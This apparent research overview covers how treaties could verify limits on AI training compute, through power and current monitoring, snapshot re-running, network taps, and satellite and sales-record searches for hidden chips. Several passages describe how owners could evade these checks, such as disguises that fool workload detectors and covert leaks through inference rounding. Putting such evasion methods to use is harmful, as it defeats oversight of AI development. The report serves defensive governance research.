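The easiest check is to calculate the size of a declared run in several ways and compare the results. Suppose a developer reports that 1,000 H100s spent 25 days training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 7.2 trillion tokens. The model formula gives 6 × 20 billion × 7.2 trillion, or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware formula gives the same total if the chips reached 40% of their rated speed. Inspectors could also meter the power. At 700 watts each, the chips would use 420 megawatt-hours, or about 1.75 × 10^-12 joules per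 operation, which inspectors could compare with measurements on similar chips. If the developer rented the chips, inspectors could also check the cloud company's bills.

Comparing totals would catch careless reports and crude lies, but a careful liar could pass because the developer supplies most of the numbers. If the chips actually reached 50% of their rated speed, the run took 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's ban threshold. The developer could hide this by understating both the utilisation and the amount of text so that the two totals still matched.

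The power meter doesn't establish what the chips are doing, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its voltage, all of which the owner controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a reading of total energy could leave room for, as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed. For NVIDIA's A100, the worst-case figure was 116%, a cautious upper bound that can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The paper also gives a schedule that hid at least 41% while using the same energy as honest work.

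The bound fell to 5.9% when inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the owner accepted further restrictions. This is a large improvement but may not be enough for a low threshold. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

Totals also can't distinguish 10^24 FLOP of training from 10^24 FLOP of inference. For that, inspectors need evidence of the work itself.

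### Snapshots, transcripts and re-running

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme in which chips record traces of their work and developers have to explain them. It has six steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the chip briefly and copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It also records a hash of this snapshot, which inspectors can use later to confirm that nobody has altered the copy.
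2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved along the way. At first, inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer identifies the transcript of the run that produced the snapshot.
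5. The developer loads the transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. Programs on the same cluster add up the run's FLOP and check any other rules. Inspectors learn whether the run passed, but they don't see the data or the parameters.

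The cluster repeats only samples because repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original. Small rounding differences would also build up until the two runs no longer matched, but they stay small over a short segment. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of training, also relies on the fact that a few steps from a known starting point, with known data, give the same result apart from rounding.

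If a developer had faked 5% of a transcript's segments, a random sample of 45 segments would include at least one fake 90% of the time. For a transcript with 1,000 segments, re-running that sample would take 4.5% of the original run's compute.

But the cluster also has to detect a fake when it repeats one, and Shavit leaves this as an open problem. Researchers had already fooled earlier tests of this kind, and a state might use more compute to make a convincing fake than it used for the real run. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed the detection of deceptive code and data as unsolved.

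Shavit suggests some ways to make faking harder. Developers could commit to their settings and data before training starts, when they can't yet know which parameters the snapshots will capture. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. A treaty could also require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can check, so that nobody could report one long run as several short ones. This rule would need an exception for post-training, which always starts from an existing model.

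The scheme also depends on the firmware. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, but this usually leaves damage that an inspector could find. Many older chips lack the necessary features. AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to detect whether a chip was training a neural network. Until someone finds a way, owners would have to exempt some chips from recording, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

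### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. The chance of doing so is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips with evidence)^(number of chips inspected)

Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s and continues a run past the 10^24 FLOP limit, using another 10^24 FLOP over the next 30 days. At full rated speed, this takes 386 chips. In Shavit's example, each chip takes snapshots at random times, about once every ten days on average, so 95% of those 386 chips would take at least one during the month. About 367 chips, or 3.7% of the total, would hold evidence of the run. An inspector who examined 62 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that did.

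A violation is hardest for inspectors to catch when the chips run at full speed, because at a lower speed the owner would have to use more of them. Snapshots from before the run passed the limit don't prove a violation, since the developer could still have stopped in time. The example therefore uses a run that reaches 2 × 10^24 FLOP. To catch a smaller violation, inspectors would have to check more chips.

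Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would improve the owner's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Each monthly inspection would be less likely to find one of those chips, but there would be more inspections before the run ended.

More inspections are needed when there are more chips, and fewer when the training run is larger. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same formula, catching a year-long violation at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.5 million inspections a year if the world has 20 million H100s. That would require about 1,500 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year.

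### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. One is security features inside the chips. Two use equipment outside the chips: network taps, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat several at once. The layers based on people need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

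The study covers thousands of chips running for several months. Verification under the MIRI draft would be much harder because its thresholds apply to far smaller clusters and shorter runs.

The table compares the main technical methods.

| Method | What inspectors receive | What stays secret | What must be trusted | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and re-running | Hashes, and a pass or fail | Parameters, data and code | Chip firmware and a shared cluster | Proposal without a secure protocol |
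| Other on-chip security features | Signed records of what a chip ran | Parameters, data and code | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some features common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | The traffic itself | The physical seal around the building | Detailed design, not built |
| Limits on links between servers | Cable layout and switch settings | All the computing | Seals on cables and switches | Ordinary equipment, but training methods keep changing |
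| Power meter for a building | Power, several times a second | Parameters, data and code | The meter and its wiring | Simulations |
| Current probe on each chip | Current, many thousands of times a second | Most details, though some may leak | The probe and the reference recordings | Tests on single chips |

On-chip features could give inspectors the most detailed record, but rival states would have to trust hardware that one of them may have designed. Another problem that Baker and colleagues consider unsolved is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Equipment outside the chip avoids some of this difficulty and can work with chips that owners already have.

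### Recognising training from electric current

A training step has three phases: the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update. Inference has only the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether this difference shows in the current a chip draws.

Researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models left out of its training data. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip draws less current while it waits for its memory during that phase.

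Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. For three of the disguises, the program caught at least 99% of the recordings after learning only from the other disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. A state could still try disguises that nobody has tested.

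Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a program only on recordings of declared work, in this case the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or running inference. The program flagged anything that didn't resemble those recordings, so Kimpson did not need to anticipate how training might be disguised. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

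The alarm went off falsely once in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. If that rate held for 10,000 chips with a probe on each, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could choose to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run needs many chips, but nobody has tested such a rule. An alarm also shows only that the work wasn't declared, whether or not it was AI work, and non-AI work kept the alarm on almost all the time.

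The reference recordings are the weak point, because if they contain training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Leaving out a permitted activity is easier to notice, since it causes constant alarms. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and later test the monitor with known training that resembles what they want to catch. They would also need to record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

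The owner also has reason to worry about the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a network's architecture and parameters from similar physical signals. Inspectors may be able to reduce this risk by recording less detail, since the program worked almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements.

Both studies used one chip at a time, and Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing demand. Kimpson's method would need a reference for every kind of declared work.

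### Metering a whole building

One meter on a building's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange corrections, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. Inference requests arrive irregularly, so they don't produce a steady rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even as the speed of that rhythm drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. It needed only two readings a second.

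Only one of eight disguises defeated the method over five-minute periods, hiding training in up to 73% of them. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by between 93% and 267%, so a violator would have to use more chips or take longer.

All the power readings came from a mathematical model, and no one has yet confirmed the results in a real data centre. The simulated training run accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power. A run on 1,000 chips in a building with 100,000 would account for only about 1%, and its regular power pattern would be much harder to detect. Other work with a regular cycle could also be mistaken for training.

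### Watching and limiting network traffic

Training also leaves a pattern in network traffic, but inspectors can see it only from inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that chips exchange corrections on a data centre's internal network, while only modest and occasional traffic crosses the centre's outer boundary.

A monitor at the boundary could still stop the results of hidden work from leaving. Harack and colleagues (2025) of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a "digital perimeter" around a data centre, which would record a commitment to all the traffic crossing it. The owner could not change the record later, so inspectors could ask the owner to account for any part of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a detailed design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

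The device sits on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stores the original data. When inspectors later choose a hash, the owner takes the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the data fits the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

Simple optical splitters give the owner and the inspectors each a copy of what the device sends. The owner can confirm that inspectors receive only hashes, and inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed the hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Both still have to trust the physical monitoring of the building, because the design fails if data can leave by another route.

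The device would keep a finished model inside the building, but it wouldn't prevent a forbidden training run there. Keeping the model there is useful while the agreement lasts. However, a state that expelled the inspectors would have the model immediately, with no need for a breakout period.

Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for the internal network, which could detect the training itself. Baker and colleagues consider analyzing this network's traffic an unsolved problem, because inspectors would have to confirm from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

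Another approach is to limit the bandwidth between servers so that training is impractical but inference is still possible. For a model with 40 billion parameters, one exchange of corrections during training takes about 640 gigabits. Inference needs much less. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token takes about 200 bytes to send, so an eight-chip server would send about 26 megabits a second. If links were capped at that speed, one exchange of corrections would take nearly seven hours, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

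Large models need several servers even for inference, so fast links would have to remain within small groups. Inspectors would then have to check that the groups stayed separate. This approach needs little new technology and reveals almost nothing about the owner's work. However, researchers keep looking for ways to train with less communication.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognise

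The methods for detecting training look for parameter updates, a steady rhythm or heavy traffic between servers. Reinforcement learning can produce less of all three for the same amount of computing, because much of it is inference. In the earlier example of a reinforcement learning step, generating attempts took 77% of the operations.

In reinforcement learning, the servers that generate attempts don't need to exchange corrections with each other. A limit on links that made pre-training impractical might therefore slow reinforcement learning much less. A monitor looking for pre-training traffic would also find less of it.

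Existing tests give little idea of how serious this is. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training and Kimpson recorded two, but none was reinforcement learning. The gap matters more under the MIRI draft, which sets its limit on post-training at a tenth of the threshold for its general ban. Inspectors would therefore have to detect the smallest violations in the kind of training that looks most like permitted work.

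Shavit's scheme also has trouble with reinforcement learning, because the developer can't commit in advance to training data that the model produces during the run. The developer could record each batch of data as the model produced it, but this would give inspectors weaker evidence than a commitment made before training.

### Re-running declared inference

Inspectors could check the inference itself. The owner would log every request and response, along with the model version and settings, and give inspectors hashes of the log. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and a trusted cluster would rerun those requests. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported 0.1% of the entries, however long the log was.

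The log would also help inspectors detect reinforcement learning. A cluster can repeat a response only if it has the exact parameters that produced it, so each change to the model would appear in the log. Inspectors could then ask for the declared training run behind each new version. They could also compare the log with the traffic leaving the building, because responses to customers are sent out, while attempts generated for training usually don't need to be.

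Repeating inference exactly is difficult because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors must therefore tolerate small deviations, which a dishonest owner could use to send hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. They regard this as the largest remaining gap in their design.

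It may be possible to close the gap. The same hardware, running the same software on the same group of requests, can already produce identical results. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. A treaty could require owners to use such software and log the details needed to repeat each calculation.

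Cryptography might remove the need for a trusted cluster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a response came from a particular model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving even 1% of responses would nearly double the compute used for inference, while re-running 1% on a trusted cluster would add about 1%.

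Re-running and proofs both confirm that the declared work took place, but the same chips may also have done other work. Inference often uses only a small part of a chip's rated speed, so a data centre can be busy serving customers and still have spare capacity. Inspectors would have to estimate how much chip time the declared work needed and ask what the chips did the rest of the time. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as another open research problem.

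### What existed by late 2026

In 2026, researchers moved from general proposals to experiments. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used an H200 and probe hosted by the company Amodo Design, and all three published their recordings so that others can develop better detectors or disguises. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in Time magazine in August, reported on the small group of engineers working on such technology. A workshop on verification in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, which co-hosted the workshop.

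Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration of their boundary device in a few months. They suggest starting with one inference server, one gateway and one server to check the results. This setup would show whether the parts work together. Specialists would then have to test the device by attacking it, since a treaty would need equipment that can withstand a government's best hackers.

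These tools were not ready for a treaty in December 2026. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert, concludes that a training pause agreed now would probably mean shutting data centres down until working tools allowed them to restart. With working tools, governments would have to give up much less to join an agreement, which is a strong reason to pay for the tools before anyone negotiates one.

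## Finding chips that were not declared

Checks on how chips are used cover only the data centres that owners have declared. Inspectors could meter every chip and re-run every job at 500 declared sites and still miss an undeclared 501st. A state with a secret site would have good reason to follow the rules at its declared ones, so compliance there is hardly evidence that it has no other chips.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divided the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks for governments: keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that were not declared. They argue that as algorithms improve and a violation takes less compute, the search for undeclared chips will fail first.

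A lower threshold makes undeclared chips harder to find, because a smaller site gives fewer outward signs and more buildings could plausibly contain it. Monitoring and tracking deal with chips that inspectors already know about. A lower threshold gives inspectors more of these chips to watch, but each is as easy to watch as before, and they can cut the power if their instruments aren't good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a low enough threshold would make small secret chip factories feasible, but they expect such factories to be easier to find than the clusters that matter at that threshold. Two of the eight proposals they compare include no method of searching for hidden chips.

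### What satellites can see

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and most large data centres remove it with equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for finding AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can also roughly estimate a site's power from the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time, so a foreign government could use this method to check whether a declared site is much bigger than its owner reported.

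Koopmanschap and Barten work out how much weaker these signs are at smaller sites. The table's last column uses a 2023 estimate they cite, which probably misses some company-owned and Chinese sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
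| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for a site of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

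The evidence that satellites work down to 10 MW comes mainly from one experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

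Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings would give inspectors 10,000 false leads.

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre from a tip. For example, after the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. By 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. That is about three times the share that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July. However, the figure mostly measures how well researchers can find sites that nobody is hiding.

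Even some large sites are hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. For now, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually be recognised.

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

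### Electricity records

Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators could therefore search utilities' records for large customers whose demand hardly changes. At 10 MW, the list of candidates is probably short enough to check. It would also include smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States). Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre. At 100 kW, the candidates would include ordinary businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment, of which there are millions in the United States alone.

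A foreign government needs the local utility's cooperation to see these records. Scher and colleagues expect states to share them fairly readily because they are less sensitive than most intelligence. Satellite images can also show the transmission lines that the largest sites need, and burying those lines would take long, visible construction work.

Utility records don't show power that a site generates itself. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They also cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After two years at that rate, a 10 MW site would hold nearly 26,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The largest cluster that satellites and meters might miss would therefore grow even if neither method got worse.

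### Sales records and smuggling

Governments can learn that some chips were not declared without knowing where those chips are. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies and comparing them with what owners declare. They expect that even a classified government programme left some trace when it bought its chips. Baker and colleagues add that data centres contain many other specialised parts, so their suppliers could also help.

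Comparing the number of chips a company imported with the number at its sites can reveal that some are unaccounted for. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese customers access to American chips, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Outsiders can do some of this work from public sources. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes for restricted chips into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

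Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. The first started from publicly alleged cases, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled them up by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

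These figures are evidence against the claim that the search for hidden chips fails first. The chips left the supply chain while the United States was trying to keep them out of China, so chip tracking has already failed at a scale where satellite searches should still work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the United States had no complete register of chips and no inspectors in China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have agreed to help find them. But Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave legal and political obstacles out of their analysis, so even if they are right about which task is technically hardest, a different one may fail first.

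Sales records also put an upper limit on the size of a secret project, since it can't use more chips than are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten put this limit at roughly a million chips, but smuggling makes their estimate less reliable because the records may list a chip under a buyer that no longer has it.

### People who know about a site

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and AI researchers, and any of them could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for such reports. It also proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. Investigators would run sting operations, posing as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join it or owners willing to rent it chips.

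Whistleblower reports are more likely when more people know about a site. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%, compared with under 10% if only ten people know. A government can choose staff for their loyalty and punish their families if they talk, so 1% may be too high. Scher and colleagues nevertheless rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign governments at every size of cluster, down to sixteen H100-equivalents. That seems optimistic for a cluster that a few technicians could run.

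International officials could also interview people who build and supply data centres, but the host government would have to let them. Intelligence agencies don't need permission to recruit spies or intercept communications. They can also detect the vibration of cooling machinery, which might help with underground sites, but the sensors have to be close by. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites.

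### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit an undeclared site because another party suspects that it holds chips. A large data centre is unmistakable from the inside, so a visit can quickly confirm or dispel the suspicion, provided the inspectors have the right address and the host state lets them in before anyone can move the chips.

States have argued over such visits before. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from natural events.

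One possible compromise is an international search warrant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a design in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve each search. This would prevent the host from simply refusing to investigate itself and its rivals from searching wherever they liked.

The table shows whose cooperation each method needs. The last column gives the smallest cluster for which Scher and colleagues rate the method very useful for checking another country. These ratings are their judgement and aren't based on tests.

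| Method | Cooperation needed | Smallest cluster (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | 10,000 |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to use the airspace | 10,000 |
| Electricity records | Local utilities | 10,000 |
| Sales and supply records | Chip and server companies, and the states where they operate | 16 |
| Whistleblowers | None, though legal protection helps | 16 |
| Interviews | The host government | None, but somewhat useful at every size |
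| Challenge inspections | The host government | 100 |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bring the largest clusters under monitoring first. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored by the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most of these deadlines fall just before a cluster of that size could break the ban. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 100 would take about 117. The schedule covers clusters that owners report or domestic authorities can find. For secret state projects, the draft relies on intelligence work throughout the agreement.

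### When a state hides the chips

The size limits for satellites and electricity records hold only if nobody is trying to hide the site. A government trying to hide one can reduce most of the outward signs or make them look like those of another industry, and it controls the utilities, the airspace and the building permits. Baker and colleagues expect sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden to be hard to find with satellite images and public information. They also suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms, since extra chips would be less conspicuous in a building that is supposed to use a lot of power.

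Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence. They think a site at the upper end would be hard to hide, but stress that the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain. The uncertainty matters because, by MIRI's figures, even 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the ban threshold in a little over a day.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI compute China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began preparing a year before a deal and both sides acted competently. Its 80% interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. That would be 50,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents if the world had 50 million. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

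### Combining several methods

Several weak methods can be strong together. Suppose that over a year satellites have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden site, electricity records 40%, supply records 30% and whistleblowers 30%. If the methods are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance that all four miss the site is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147

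The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 85%.

The detection methods are unlikely to be independent, because the same government would be trying to evade all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent because a site that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But a government careful enough to disguise the building would probably also think about the site's power supply, purchases and the loyalty of its staff.

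The table shows how much this matters if half of all violators are careless and half are careful. Each method's average chance of success is the same as before.

| Method | Average | Careless violator | Careful violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Electricity records | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Supply records | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Whistleblowers | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| **At least one succeeds** | **67%** | **99%** | **34%** |

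The combined chance of detection falls from 85% to 67%, although no single method has become worse on average. Nearly all the failures involve careful violators, who escape about two times in three. Treaty designers worry most about rival governments, which are likely to be careful. Past successes would also make the methods look better than they are, because most of the sites investigators had found would belong to careless violators.

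### MIRI's reply to the objection that states would cheat

Critics of the MIRI draft object that a country such as China would sign it and then run a secret project. MIRI's governance team accepts that some chips would go undetected, and one member guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. But the team argues that a secret project would also need some of the few hundred researchers who may be critical to frontier development, and that inspectors could watch those researchers. The number of hidden chips would also fall as they wore out.

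The range of that guess is wide enough to change the conclusion. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, and many of the chips would probably fail before then. With 500,000, it would take about two months.

MIRI also argues that governments that signed such an agreement would have little reason to build a superintelligence secretly, because it expects them to sign only if they believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. These governments would also accept intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars on better ones if the existing methods proved too weak. If other governments discovered a secret project, they could start with diplomacy and sanctions. The draft agreement also permits them to sabotage or attack the site as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues hope that this threat would deter cheating.

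MIRI's team has also considered letting international authorities run a closely supervised project with as many chips as a secret project might have, to learn how far the secret one could get. The member who discusses this idea is undecided, because the authorities might create the danger they were trying to measure.

The argument about motives is weakest for a government that signs for other reasons, such as slowing a rival or avoiding sanctions. That government might think it could control a superintelligence, or that its rival was already cheating. The threat of force works only if other states can tell when to use it. A careful violator would leave ambiguous evidence, such as a gap in sales records or an unexplained power plant, and its rivals would have to decide whether that was enough to justify attacking a nuclear-armed state.

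## How proposals to pause training depend on what is counted

An agreement can still work if some chips go uncounted, as long as they provide little compute compared with what a violation requires. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 uncounted H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only three days to reach 10^24. Missing those chips could therefore undermine a proposal that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP but matter little to one that caps them at 10^27.

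### The limits compared

Besides the MIRI draft, three proposals give numbers. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop all training above a threshold. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists this in the comparison as a ban at 10^25 FLOP, but the 2025 paper mentions that figure only as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny.

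Other proposals don't depend on the size of a run. Dean and Larsen would cap the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by following Plan A, a policy that begins with a halt to all new training. The simplest option is to switch off every AI chip.

The last column of the table shows how long a cluster at the hardware limit, running at full 16-bit speed, would take to reach the training limit.

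| Proposal | Training it forbids | Hardware limit | Shortest time to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 16 H100s outside monitored sites | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above a ceiling, such as 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, also an example | 28 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s | 3 years |
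| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s | 116 days |
| Research-compute cap | None | 15% of a company's compute for capabilities research | – |
| Plan A | All new training, until the parties agree on rules | None | – |
| Complete shutdown | All | No AI chip may run | – |

Under Aguirre's numbers, one legal data centre could finish a forbidden run in four months, so inspectors would have to watch what it does. *A Narrow Path* relies more on its hardware limit, which falls at about the size where satellites can usually recognise a data centre. A cluster that broke the limit would therefore be visible from above unless somebody had hidden it well. MIRI concedes that its threshold of sixteen H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

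The proposals also differ in how far they would roll back existing AI. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's limit is 500 times lower. A limit of 10^27 is twice as high, so it would have allowed those runs but little growth beyond them. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they passed 10^27 in 2026, and that limit would now also require developers to return to smaller runs.

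### Why MIRI's limit is so low

MIRI wants a threshold that allows the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. It accepts that setting the limit too low would lose a great deal of value. But nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and MIRI doesn't think existing forecasting methods can settle the question. Scaling laws predict a model's error, which still has to be connected to what the model can do, and they assume that methods and data quality stay the same.

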